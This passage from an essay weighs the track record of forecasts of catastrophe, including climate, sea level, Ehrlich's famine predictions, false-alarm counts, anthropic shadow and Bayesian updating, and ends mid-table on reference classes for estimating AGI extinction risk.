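The remaining disagreement is whether RCP8.5 was a remote possibility in 2011 or impossible. Pielke is right to judge a scenario by the evidence available when it was made, and the long fall in solar prices is good evidence for his side. His analogy with boys' growth is weaker, because doctors have seen millions of boys stop growing but we have seen only one world industrialise. The Associated Press interviewed ten climate scientists for *FACT FOCUS*, and nine said the scenario was unlikely but plausible when it first appeared. However, they were defending their own field, and few climate scientists are experts on coal. Hausfather (2025), in *Moving away from high-end emissions scenarios*, thought we largely cannot know how much of the improvement was real progress and how much was bad assumptions,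 since that depends on what would have happened without the progress.

Very high warming is still possible without very high emissions. Gavin Schmidt (2026), in *Scenarios, schmenarios…*, points out that a more sensitive climate, or land and oceans that absorb less carbon as they warm, could produce similar effects from lower emissions. According to Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios*, warming in the new top scenario could exceed 4°C by 2100. Hausfather, Peters and Forster put the chance of 4°C or more under current policies at about 2%.

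### Solar power

Forecasters underestimated the growth of solar power for years. In 2009, the world had 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, and the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, expected 244 gigawatts by 2030. Capacity passed that level in 2016. The campaign group Greenpeace had forecast 921 gigawatts by 2030, but capacity reached about 1,400 gigawatts in 2023.

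Forecasters also underestimated how fast the cost of solar power would fall. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, collected 2,905 projections of the yearly fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6% a year and none was above 6%, but the actual fall was 15% a year. Over ten years, a cost of $100 would fall to $77 at the average projected rate and to $20 at the actual rate.

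Many of the modellers had capped how fast solar power could spread or set a minimum for its cost. A forecaster who extended the old price trend would have done much better, although the same method, used in 1970, would have missed global warming. Politics also helped lower the cost. Hausfather, Peters and Forster credit subsidies in Germany and Japan and, more recently, enormous Chinese investment.

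The modellers' caution about a new technology was enough, without any alarmism, to make the climate outlook seem worse than it was.

### Sea level

The IPCC did better with sea level. In 1996 it projected that the sea would most likely rise by almost 8 cm over the next 30 years, and the actual rise was 9 cm, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, which reports a 2025 paper by Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues. Satellites had only just begun to measure sea level then, so the modellers could not have fitted the projection to the satellite record.

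The IPCC's forecast of total sea-level rise was only about 1 cm too low, but it underestimated the water from melting ice sheets by more than 2 cm. It must therefore have overestimated the other sources, such as the expansion of warming seawater, by about 1 cm. The early temperature forecasts also benefited from errors that cancelled out. The ice-sheet error could matter more in future, because the ice sheets hold enough water to raise the sea by more than 60 metres.

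Later projections for individual regions have also done well. In *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, Camargo found that observations fell within the projections' 90% confidence range across 96% of the ocean's area. If the ranges were right, the figure would be about 90%, so the ranges may be slightly too wide. But neighbouring stretches of ocean rise and fall together, which makes the difference hard to interpret. These projections tended to overestimate the rise from water added to the ocean, whereas the 1996 projection had underestimated the ice sheets' contribution.

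Ice sheets are harder to forecast than the expansion of water, which physicists can measure in a laboratory. An ice sheet slides and cracks, and where it meets the ocean, warm water can melt it from below. Scientists knew little about this melting from below in 1996. In 2007 the IPCC projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s, but left out rapid changes in ice flow because it thought them too poorly understood to estimate. Schmidt reports that when modellers later ran their ice-sheet models with the warming from RCP8.5, Greenland melted more slowly in every model than in reality. The Antarctic Environments Portal reports that by 2025 satellites showed some sectors of East Antarctica losing ice, although the region had seemed to be in balance.

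### The Arctic and the Himalayas

Forecasts for Arctic sea ice went wrong in both directions. Scientists usually call the Arctic "ice-free" when less than a million square kilometres of ice remains in late summer. Around 2013, the average of the IPCC's models put the first such summer near 2100. But ice was disappearing faster than most models had predicted, and according to Carbon Brief, the models that best matched the recent losses gave a date of about 2050.

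In 2012, a year of record low Arctic sea ice, Peter Wadhams, an ocean physicist at the University of Cambridge, told the Scotsman that the summer ice would be "all gone by 2015", according to Skeptical Science. About 4.4 million square kilometres remained at the 2015 minimum. He later changed the date to 2017 or 2018, but the ice didn't disappear in those years either.

RealClimate describes the kind of graph behind the forecast for 2015 as an exponential curve drawn through estimates of the ice's thickness and extended until no ice was left. The curve didn't account for the physics of how the remaining ice would behave. The method also gave very different dates when applied to the ice's area, so there was good reason to distrust it at the time.

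The physical models may also have been better than they looked in 2012. Ice extent at the end of summer has halved since the late 1970s, but *Why the recent slowdown in Arctic sea ice loss is only temporary* (England, 2025) reports no statistically significant decline over the last 20 years or so. *Minimal Arctic sea ice loss in the last 20 years* (England, Polvani and colleagues, 2025) finds that climate models produce such pauses fairly often, and that this one could last another five to ten years. If natural variation can hide the decline for two decades, it may also have exaggerated it before then.

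Most specialists disagreed with Wadhams, but a newspaper reader could not easily have known that. One review on Science Feedback, a site where scientists check media claims, warned that such alarmism could do harm, because people may lose trust in science as a whole when spectacular predictions fail.

The IPCC's best-known mistake was its statement in 2007 that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035, or perhaps sooner, if warming continued at the current rate. The statement appeared in its volume on the effects of climate change and came from a report by the conservation group WWF, which relied on a 1999 magazine article about one glaciologist's views. Simple arithmetic would have exposed the error, because many of the larger glaciers are more than 100 metres thick and were thinning by less than a metre a year.

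The IPCC withdrew the claim in January 2010 and said it regretted the error. The date had not come from a glacier model, and it did not appear in the volume on physical science, which a different group wrote. Kraaijenbrink and colleagues (2017) later projected that even under RCP8.5, only about two-thirds of the ice in Asia's high mountains would melt by 2100. We can therefore learn something from the error about how carefully the IPCC checked its sources, but very little about how well scientists can forecast glaciers.

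### Are climate scientists too cautious?

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argue in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013) that climate scientists are more likely to understate a danger than to exaggerate it. They attribute this to scientists valuing restraint and detachment, and therefore demanding stronger proof of dramatic claims. Their examples include sea-level rise, Arctic ice and the IPCC's difficulties with the West Antarctic ice sheet.

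The examples are real, but Brysse and colleagues chose them to illustrate a thesis. The 17 temperature projections that Hausfather and others scored show no clear bias towards caution.

A simpler explanation, which fits more of the errors, is that forecasters tend to leave out what they can't yet calculate. This usually amounts to assuming that it won't change. Leaving out faster ice flow makes forecasts of sea level rise too low, while leaving out a collapse in the price of solar power makes forecasts of emissions too high. If this explanation is right, the direction of the error depends on what is missing, so readers can't correct for it by assuming that things will always be worse than scientists say. Caution may still explain why some omissions last so long.

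### Fifty million refugees

The most notorious failed forecast of human harm concerned migration. In 2005 a United Nations University institute in Bonn warned that as many as 50 million people could be fleeing environmental damage by 2010. The British environmentalist Norman Myers had earlier given a similar figure, estimating that there were 25 million environmental refugees in 1995 and that the total could double by 2010. Myers had relied heavily on the number of people living in places with severe environmental problems, and critics objected that he had little evidence about how many of them would leave.

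In 2011 the journalist Gavin Atkins compared recent census figures with a UN map illustrating the forecast. Several of the islands the map marked as likely sources of refugees had gained people. The UN Environment Programme then removed the map from its website.

The forecast can't be scored, because whether it was close or badly wrong depends on a definition of "refugee" chosen afterwards. The Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre, which tracks people forced to move within their own countries, estimated that sudden disasters, mostly floods and storms, drove about 42 million people from their homes in 2010. Counting all of them as refugees would arguably make the forecast nearly right. But many of them soon went home, many of the floods would have happened without climate change, and the forecast was about slow and lasting damage such as spreading desert.

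Myers's method also left little room for adaptation. Farmers change crops, cities build defences, and governments warn people before a storm arrives. The World Meteorological Organization found that weather disasters killed more than 50,000 people a year in the 1970s and fewer than 20,000 a year in the 2010s, although the number of recorded disasters rose. Someone who forecast the storms perfectly but assumed each would kill as many people as before would have greatly overestimated the deaths.

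The likely temperatures have come down since 2011, but the expected harm from each degree of warming has gone up. The IPCC groups the dangers of climate change into five broad "reasons for concern", and Hausfather, Peters and Forster note that its latest assessment raised the risk in all five for a given amount of warming.

### The cost of a degree

Economists have tried to express the harm as a share of income, but their estimates differ widely. One approach is to estimate the losses in farming, health, energy use and so on, and add them up. Nordhaus, who pioneered such models, put the loss at about 2% of world income for 3°C of warming. Another approach is to measure how economies have responded to unusually hot years and extrapolate. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (2015) used this method and estimated that average income in 2100 would be 23% lower under RCP8.5 than without climate change.

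Kotz, Levermann and Wenz (2024), in *The economic commitment of climate change*, estimated much larger losses. They used records from about 1,600 regions and allowed the effects of a hot year to persist for several years. They found that climate change would cut world income by 19% within 26 years, whatever happened to emissions, and by about 60% by 2100 if emissions stayed high. A network of central banks built the results into the scenarios that banks use to test their finances.

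Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang (2025) found that much of the loss projected by Kotz and colleagues depended on Uzbekistan, which has about a thousandth of the world's output. Its economic data for the late 1990s contained implausibly large swings. Without that country, the loss projected for 2100 fell from 62% to 23%. Kotz and colleagues corrected the data and revised their method, which gave a loss of 17% by mid-century and a wider margin of error. They agreed that the changes were too large for a correction and retracted the paper in December 2025.

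The revised figure for mid-century was close to the original, so the retraction did not show that climate change would do little economic damage. The greater worry is that data from one small country could change the global estimate for 2100 so much. A method that infers the effect of several degrees of permanent warming from brief, much smaller swings in temperature has to extrapolate a long way, which magnifies small errors in the data.

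All these losses are also measured against a future without climate change, in which people would probably be much richer than today. If incomes grew by 1.5% a year for 75 years, they would roughly triple. A 23% loss would then leave people about 2.3 times as rich as today, and even the retracted 62% would leave them slightly richer than now. Losses on that scale would cause immense suffering, especially as poor countries would bear more of them, but neither figure is an estimate of collapse.

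### Do forecasts get worse along the chain?

In the cases so far, climate forecasts seem less reliable the more they concern people rather than physics. But this pattern could be an illusion, because people remember the forecasts about people that failed. The table shows how each case came to attention.

| Step | Forecast | Result | Why people cite it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions | 2,905 projections of solar costs, 2010–2020 | 2.6% fall a year on average, against 15% observed | Researchers collected a large set |
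| Temperature | 17 projections, corrected for forcing | 14 consistent with observations | Researchers searched for all that qualified |
| Sea level | IPCC, 1996 | Almost 8 cm projected, 9 cm observed | It was the official projection when satellite records began |
| Sea ice | Wadhams, 2012 | No ice by 2015, against 4.4 million km² observed | It failed |
| Glaciers | IPCC, 2007 | Withdrawn in 2010 | It failed |
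| Migration | UN University, 2005 | No sign of lasting flight on the scale forecast | It failed |
| Economic loss | Several estimates for 2100 | Unknown until 2100 or later | Economists and officials use them |

It is unfair to compare all the temperature projections researchers could find with the three worst predictions anyone remembers. A fair test of migration forecasts would score every one that could be found from before some date, as Hausfather and others did for temperature. The three famous failures share a subject, but they also share two other features: none was derived from a tested model, and specialists objected to all of them.

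Disagreement among experts can test forecasts without relying on which ones people remember. If two estimates of the same quantity differ tenfold, at least one must be badly wrong. The top of the IPCC's likely range for climate sensitivity is 1.6 times the bottom. The gap is much larger for economic loss. If losses grow with the square of the warming, Nordhaus's 2% at 3°C becomes about 4% at the 4.3°C that the IPCC expected from RCP8.5. Burke and colleagues' estimate is more than five times that, and the retracted estimate was about fifteen times that.

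The famous failures are hand-picked, but forecasts of harm do seem less reliable than forecasts of temperature. Forecasters also do badly at predicting emissions, which depend on what people will burn, invent and vote for. They do best at the steps between emissions and harm, which depend mostly on physics, although ice is harder to forecast than temperature. A forecast of harm in 2100 relies on every step, so it includes the errors in the emissions forecast and adds its own.

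### Damage and existential risk

Estimates of existential risk from climate change depend on how hot the world will get and how much heat civilisation can survive. Scientists have a reasonable idea of the first, but nobody knows the second.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Hausfather, Peters and Forster's estimates for current policies imply about a 50% chance of passing 2.8°C by 2100 and a 2% chance of passing 4°C. Suppose, purely for illustration, that civilisation would collapse if the world passed 4°C and never below that. The risk of collapse by 2100 is then 2%. Now suppose that there is a 5% chance that the breaking point is really 2.8°C:

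0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 50% = 4.4%

A small doubt about the breaking point has more than doubled the risk, even though the forecast of warming hasn't changed. Most people who study existential risk would put the breaking point well above 4°C. That makes the effect stronger, because such extreme warming is less likely and more of the total risk therefore comes from the possibility that ordinary warming is enough.

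Climate scientists could narrow the range of estimates for climate sensitivity because they had physical laws, measurements and evidence of ancient climates. No such laws describe how eight billion people would respond to a hotter world, and no earlier global civilisation has gone through one. Economic models don't make up for this lack, because most leave out war and mass migration, the most likely ways for hardship to lead to collapse.

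Some people still find the models reassuring, because wars and mass flight have to start from some hardship and the models project only modest direct losses. Others reply that the losses look modest because the models leave out how one disaster can set off another. The first argument works well against the claim that heat and failed harvests alone would destroy civilisation. It works less well against the worry that, say, a water dispute could start a war between India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, because the economic loss that started such a war could be tiny as a share of world income.

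Estimates can differ enormously when there is so little evidence to constrain them. The environmental writer Mark Lynas has put the chance of a global collapse at 30 to 40% if the world warms by 3°C. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change within 100 years at about 1 in 1,000. Some of the gap arises because a collapse would count as an existential catastrophe only if it were permanent. Most of the rest comes from different views of how well people would cope. Both men could accept every IPCC temperature forecast and still disagree about this, so further success in forecasting temperature would do little to resolve their disagreement.

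## Do failed predictions of disaster count against a new warning?

We can't work out from physics alone how much hardship civilisation would survive, so people often judge a prediction of catastrophe by whether earlier ones came true, and that record looks terrible. After Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) listed his warning alongside a 1970 forecast of mass starvation and President Jimmy Carter's 1977 warning that the world could use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the next decade. The Irish Times' *AI apocalypse?* (2026) called the end of the world one of humanity's oldest "catch cries".

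In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist Mueller (2026) adds a long list of predictions about war. After the First World War, a British prime minister said that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 the eminent scholar Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war and that nothing could be done to prevent it.

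A careful skeptic argues that distinguished people predict catastrophe so readily that a new prediction hardly changes the odds of one. Morgenthau was sincere and well informed but wrong, so sincerity and credentials aren't enough to tell a true alarm from a false one. Many of the failed predictions also seem to share a cause that Easterbrook calls the "Fallacy of the Uninterrupted Trend", the habit of extending today's trend far into the future as if nobody would react to it.

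### The famine that didn't come

The best-known false alarm came from Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist. *The Population Bomb*, which he and his wife Anne published in 1968, opens by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs" (quoted in Wein, *The bomb that fizzled*). Famines killed a few million people in that decade, far fewer than he forecast. The NESS's *Ehrlich and the Collapse of Civilization* (2018) gives most of the credit to the Green Revolution, in which new crop varieties, fertiliser and irrigation greatly raised harvests. The world's population has more than doubled since 1968. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026) cites a UN projection that it will peak at just over 10 billion around 2080 and then fall.

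Some of Ehrlich's evidence was poor even at the time. His book begins with a taxi ride through a packed slum in Delhi, where he said he first knew "the feel of overpopulation". But Delhi had about 2.8 million people in 1966, when Paris had about 8 million, according to Smithsonian Magazine, so he was presumably seeing poverty more than a large population.

Ehrlich's false alarm also did harm. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, notes that Ehrlich wanted the United States to help India sterilise men who had several children, and that India sterilised more than 8 million people in 1976 and 1977, sometimes requiring sterilisation for ration cards. India's government had its own reasons for the campaign, but the geographer Dorling, in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, says that Ehrlich's emphasis on population growth influenced oppressive policies.

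In 1980 Ehrlich made a bet with the economist Julian Simon, who thought that human ingenuity would keep resources plentiful. Simon let Ehrlich choose any raw materials he expected to become more expensive. Ehrlich and his colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bought $200 worth of each on paper. By 1990 all five had become cheaper after inflation. The $1,000 basket was worth about $424, so Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for the difference, $576.07.

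Simon's win depended heavily on the dates of the bet. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) replayed it over other periods between 1900 and 2008 and found that Simon would have won only 38% of the time. The prices of metals such as tungsten are also a poor test of whether people will starve.

A second bet, which never took place, is more informative. Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered to bet that 15 trends would worsen between 1994 and 2004, including temperature, carbon dioxide and the amount of cropland per person. Simon refused, saying it was as if he had offered to bet on athletes' performances and they wanted to bet on the condition of the track. He would have lost on 11 of the 15, but his objection was fair, because farmers can feed more people from less land. Ehrlich was much better at forecasting pressure on the environment than its effects on people, and climate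 forecasts have the same weakness.

### *The Limits to Growth*

Skeptics usually list *The Limits to Growth* beside Ehrlich's book, but it is harder to score. Donella Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote it in 1972 for the Club of Rome, a group of business leaders, officials and scientists. Their computer model, World3, simulates how population, industry, food, pollution and natural resources affect one another. In the standard run, the economy grows until resources become costly to extract. Industry then has less to invest, output and food per person fall during the first half of the twenty-first century, and population falls later. The book said that growth would reach its limits within a hundred years, or by 2072, if the trends of the time continued.

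Critics often say that *The Limits to Growth* predicted the end of oil by 1992. That date comes from a table of how long known reserves would last if consumption kept growing exponentially. The same table put the date at about 2022 if reserves were five times as large, so neither date was a forecast of when oil would run out.

Supporters say that events have matched the model. Graham Turner (2008) found that 30 years of data had followed the standard run fairly closely. Gaya Herrington (2021) found a closer match with two other runs, one with twice the resources, which still ends in collapse, and one with rapid technological progress, which ends in a milder decline. But these runs all look much alike until about now, because the economy grows through the late twentieth century in each of them. Data from those decades can't show which ending, if any, is right. Economists such as Nordhaus objected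 from the start that models of this kind left too little room for prices and inventions to respond to scarcity, and the coming decades will test that objection better than past ones. For now, the book can't be counted as either a successful or a failed prediction.

### Twenty-six alarms, none of them accurate

Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, who had audited the IPCC's forecasting methods, tried to replace such anecdotes with a count. They wanted to forecast the outcome of the alarm over global warming from the outcomes of similar alarms. They searched the literature and asked experts for examples, which produced 71 proposals (Green 2011, *The Global Warming Alarm*). They kept 26 that met their criteria. Each had to involve a forecast of human catastrophe from people's effects on the environment, endorsement by experts, politicians and the media, and calls for strong action. The outcome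 also had to be known.

Green and Armstrong then scored each case separately and compared their scores. For accuracy, a forecast got +1 if it was right, 0 if the effect was minor or absent, and −1 if things went in the opposite direction. Armstrong presented the preliminary results to a committee of the US House of Representatives in March 2011. His written testimony, *Research to date on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm* (Armstrong, Green and Soon, 2011), reported that none of the 26 forecasts was correct, and that governments intervened in 23 cases, never effectively, and did harm in 20. It concluded that the obvious forecast was that the global warming alarm would turn out the same way. The world has warmed by nearly half a degree since 2011.

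The 26 false alarms surprisingly include asbestos and lung disease, lead in petrol, second-hand tobacco smoke, acid rain, and CFC damage to the ozone layer. Asbestos still kills many thousands of people every year. A University of Vermont course reading, *The Eco-Illogical Cycle and Climate Change*, uses leaded petrol, CFCs and the insecticide DDT as examples of useful and profitable products that did serious harm. Public health experts had warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s. Green and Armstrong scored the DDT alarm on whether the chemical harms people, although much of *Silent Spring*, the 1962 book that started the alarm, was about birds and other wildlife.

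The statistician Gelman (2013), in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, liked Green and Armstrong's general approach and checked the two cases he knew about. They had given a score of −1 to the forecast about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer. Taken literally, that score means radon saves lives. They also gave −1 to the forecast about power lines and cancer, which should score 0 because the consensus is that power lines have no effect. Gelman also doubted that either case was comparable to global warming, because nobody thought radon or power lines could harm more than a small part of the population.

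The findings seemed "insensitive to which analogies are included", according to an abstract of the study reprinted in Our Climate Today's *Paper* (2010). That was almost inevitable, because every case had been scored as a failure and removing some would still leave only failures. The more important test is to score the cases differently. If asbestos, leaded petrol, tobacco smoke and radon count as accurate alarms, the share of true alarms rises from zero to 4 in 26, or 15%. Adding CFCs and acid rain raises it to 23%.

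Even with a corrected score, the list wouldn't be a fair sample. Green and Armstrong asked experts for cases of "alarm", a word people tend to keep for warnings that came to nothing. When a warning proves right, people remember it as a discovery. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner (2013), writing for the European Environment Agency, examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and judged that only four were clear cases of governments regulating a harmless thing. The other 84 warnings weren't necessarily true, since many were still unresolved or had never led to any regulation. But the two teams reached nearly opposite results from overlapping cases, which is a reason to be wary of any single number for how often alarms come true.

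### Warnings that people acted on

Another problem with the CFC case is that the worst of the forecast damage never happened, possibly because governments acted on the warning. A warning that fails to come true because people act on it is a self-defeating prediction. Counting it as a false alarm would be wrong, because the damage would have happened if people had ignored it.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. Each chlorine atom could destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that shields the Earth's surface from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica, far worse than the gradual thinning models had predicted. Governments agreed to restrict CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987,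 and later tightened the agreement into a ban.

Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues (2009) modelled a world without restrictions on ozone-depleting gases, in which production kept growing by 3% a year. By 2020 that world had lost 17% of its ozone compared with 1980, and by 2065 it had lost 67%. The radiation that causes sunburn roughly tripled in northern summers. In the real world, ozone outside the polar regions is only a few percent below its earlier level. A 2022 UN assessment projected that ozone would recover to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

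Nobody knows whether production would have grown by 3% a year, and a lower figure would make the treaty look less important. Claims about what climate policy has achieved have a similar weakness. But there is good evidence for the rest of the account. Scientists had measured the chlorine in the Antarctic stratosphere and found that it was destroying ozone. After governments restricted CFCs, the chlorine levelled off and began to fall, and the ozone stopped declining.

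The "millennium bug", or Y2K, is a more doubtful example of a failed prediction. Many old programs stored years as two digits, so they might have read 2000 as 1900 and failed. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Programmers who made the repairs say their work prevented the failures. Skeptics such as the economist John Quiggin answer that countries that had done much less, including Italy and Russia, had about as few problems.

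This comparison between people who acted and people who didn't is the right kind of evidence, but it isn't decisive. The countries that did little often relied less on computers, and they benefited when software companies elsewhere fixed their products. There were also some real failures. In England, more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome because of a fault of this kind. The bug was real, but the predictions that power grids and banking systems would collapse were probably exaggerated, and some of the money was probably wasted.

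Anyone can claim that a predicted disaster didn't happen because people acted on the warning, so the claim needs evidence. For ozone, there are measurements of the cause and its decline, while for Y2K there is only a muddled comparison between countries. Ehrlich can't use this defence, because plant breeders had begun the work behind the Green Revolution in the 1940s, before his warning, and he had said that crash programmes would not prevent the famine.

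Mueller's examples about nuclear war are harder to judge. He approvingly quotes a New York Times editorial saying that human society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to". But societies decide to restrain things partly because someone has warned them. If fear of nuclear war made leaders more careful during the Cold War, some of the predictions that Mueller ridicules may have helped to keep the peace, though nobody can test this.

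### What the lists leave out

Some lists of failed predictions can't supply a base rate because they have no place for successful ones. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, sorts forecasts about AI into "closed (falsified)" and "open", with no category for forecasts that came true. Trump's list of hoaxes has the same problem.

The lists also contain warnings that were partly right. In *the doomers were right*, the blogger algon33 goes through some of the warnings that people like to mock. Machines did put textile workers out of work, and coffee houses did become places where people plotted revolution. The blogger thinks the benefits were well worth the losses, which is reasonable. But warning that something will do harm is different from warning that it will do more harm than good, and people who call the first kind of warning false because the benefits were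 greater will count too many false alarms.

A list of failed warnings also leaves out the opposite mistake, ignoring real dangers. In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander listed, on Astral Codex Ten, dangers that people worried about too little until they had done great damage, such as tobacco, lead in petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. People could be prone both to panic and to ignore bad news, so a forecaster who wants to correct for panic would need to know that it is more common than ignoring bad news. Alexander thinks that "nobody has done" the work to establish this, and that it may be impossible in principle.

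### Extinctions that nobody could record

No warning of human extinction has come true, but the record would look the same even if extinction were likely, because nobody would survive to record a warning that did.

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2010) called this blind spot the *anthropic shadow*. Suppose that some kind of disaster has probability P of striking, and that when it strikes it has probability Q of killing everyone. Among the worlds that still have people in them, the share with the disaster in their past is:

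P × (1 − Q) ÷ (1 − P × Q)

If a disaster has a 50% chance of striking and a 90% chance of killing everyone when it does, it will have struck in 0.5 × 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.45) ≈ 9% of the cases in which people survive. Survivors who estimated the danger by counting past disasters would put it at 9% instead of 50%, and the underestimate would be worse for a deadlier disaster.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that the historical record is not biased, as it would be by survivorship bias, by the fact that only survivors can examine it. His critics and supporters disagree about whether our survival counts as evidence. If one world has a 50% risk of extinction each century and another has a 1% risk, their chances of lasting ten centuries are about 1 in 1,000 and 90%. If survival counts as evidence, it favours the safer world by a factor of about 900. If it doesn't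 count, because only survivors can ask the question, it favours neither.

Thomas's side seems right in ordinary cases. If every shot from a firing squad misses, the prisoner has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss, even though he could not have wondered about it if they had killed him. Philosophers still disagree about stranger cases, such as a universe so large that some people would survive somewhere however high the risk.

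The dispute hardly matters for AI, however. If survival counts as evidence, the fact that our species has lived with asteroids and volcanoes for some 300,000 years is strong evidence that they rarely cause extinction. But we have lived with nuclear weapons for only about 80 years, and AI systems far more capable than people don't exist yet, so our survival so far is very little evidence of how dangerous such systems would be.

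### When an old mistake is relevant

Alexander wrote his essay in reply to a social media thread that compared fears about AI with old fears about coffee. Its point was roughly that people once worried about coffee, coffee was fine, and so AI will be fine too. Alexander called the imagined disaster a "coffeepocalypse" and said he could find no sensible argument in the thread. Everyone already knows that people have worried about something harmless at least once, so readers learn nothing new when a writer goes looking for an example and finds one. They would learn a little from a past worry drawn at random.

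In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander applied the same standard to a story from his own side. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, likes to recall that Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an expert was once wrong to call something impossible, but it's no better evidence that dangerous AI is possible than the failed predictions about coffee are that it's impossible.

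Failed predictions count against a new warning when it repeats the reasoning behind them. In 2018 Ehrlich said that the collapse of civilisation within decades was a "near certainty". The NESS replied that his earlier error didn't make him wrong this time, but was a reason for skepticism if he was relying on the same premises. His response to critics did not suggest that he had dropped them. According to the Washington Examiner's *The dark legacy of Paul Ehrlich's Population Bomb*, he wrote in 2022 that "If I'm always wrong so is science", because other scientists had reviewed his work. The Conversation's *A long fuse*, marking the fiftieth anniversary of *The Population Bomb*, described the bomb as "still ticking", a claim that is hard to refute because it no longer gives a date.

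His failure is therefore evidence about famine forecasts that project population growth forward but ignore farming. It's weaker evidence about scientists who predict disaster outside their own field, and weaker still about warnings that AI systems could escape human control, which don't involve crops or birth rates. It still has some relevance to these warnings, because the same love of a dramatic story could motivate all of them.

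People also count some warnings as failures too soon. Another of Alexander's essays describes someone who keeps raising the dose of an untested drug. A friend warns that 100 mg might not be safe, then says the same about 250 mg and 500 mg. None of these doses does harm, so the person stops listening, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander concludes that saying "maybe this will happen now" isn't a failed prediction just because it hasn't happened yet.

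How much the failed warnings count against the friend depends on how sure the friend was. If the friend had given each of the first three doses a 5% chance of being fatal, those estimates implied an 86% chance of surviving all three, so survival gives little reason to doubt the friend. If the friend had said 50% each time, the implied chance was only 12.5%, so survival gives the person some reason to doubt the friend's judgement, but it doesn't justify taking 1,000 mg.

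The same reasoning answers Mueller's complaint that today's AI alarmists are "cagey". They give a 10% chance of extinction in a decade, so if everyone is still alive they can say that they were 90% right. No single outcome could refute them, which is a real drawback, but a large set of such warnings can be tested. If 44 separate warnings each gave a disaster a 10% chance, and those estimates were accurate, there would be only a 1-in-100 chance that none of the disasters happened. If none did, we could reasonably conclude that the estimates were too high. This test works for floods and epidemics, but for extinction it works only as long as none has happened, because afterwards nobody would be left to run it.

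### How far should an alarm move the odds?

Bayes' rule shows what a record full of false alarms does and does not imply. Suppose there is a 1% chance that some new technology will cause a disaster, before anyone has said anything about it. Suppose also that experts raise an alarm over 90% of real dangers and 20% of false ones. These are invented figures. The likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 20 = 4.5, so:

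posterior odds = (1 ÷ 99) × 4.5 = 4.5 ÷ 99

The probability is 4.5 ÷ 103.5, or 4.3%. The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions.

| Chance before the alarm | Alarms over real dangers | Alarms over false ones | Likelihood ratio | Chance after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 4.3% |
| 1% | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| 1% | 90% | 2% | 45 | 31% |
| 1% | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 2.5% |
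| 0.1% | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 0.4% |
| 10% | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 33% |

In the first row, 10 of every 1,000 new technologies are dangerous, and experts raise the alarm over 9 of them. They also raise it over 198 of the 990 harmless ones, so 96% of their 207 alarms are false. A list of these failed predictions would make the experts look ridiculous. Yet a technology is more than four times as likely to be dangerous if experts have raised the alarm, with the probability rising from 1% to about 4.3%. If they stay silent, it falls to about 0.1%.

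So even if skeptics are right that nearly all alarms are false, a new one can still be a reason to change your mind. It would tell you almost nothing only if experts raised alarms almost as often over harmless things as over dangerous ones, as in the second row. A list of failed predictions can't show whether they do, because it leaves out the harmless technologies that nobody worried about, such as the zip fastener. Hardly anyone keeps count of those.

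The table also shows that the false-alarm rate matters more than the share of dangers that experts catch. Cutting false alarms from 20% to 2% raises the strength of a warning from 4.5 to 45, while catching every danger would raise it only to 5. Someone who wants warnings about AI to be believed therefore has good reason to criticise the careless ones.

### Choosing the class for AI

The calculation started from an invented 1%. In 2023 the economist Zach Freitas-Groff looked for real starting points. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, he collected reference classes for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do most of what people can do, and do it better. He used each class to estimate the chance that such a system would cause human extinction within 50 years.

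| Reference class | What he counted | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats | Estimates for asteroids, supernovas, biological weapons and so on | 0.005% | 0 to 0.06% |
| AI systems so far | Serious incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0.07% | 0 to 0.1% |
| Faulty products | Recalls of cars, medicines and meat | 2.3% | almost 0 to 59% |
| Threatening inventions | Past inventions that people might have feared, none of which caused extinction | 3.9% | 0.6 to 6.3% |
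| Newly dominant species | Other species that died out after a more capable one appeared | 6.7% | 0 to 67% |

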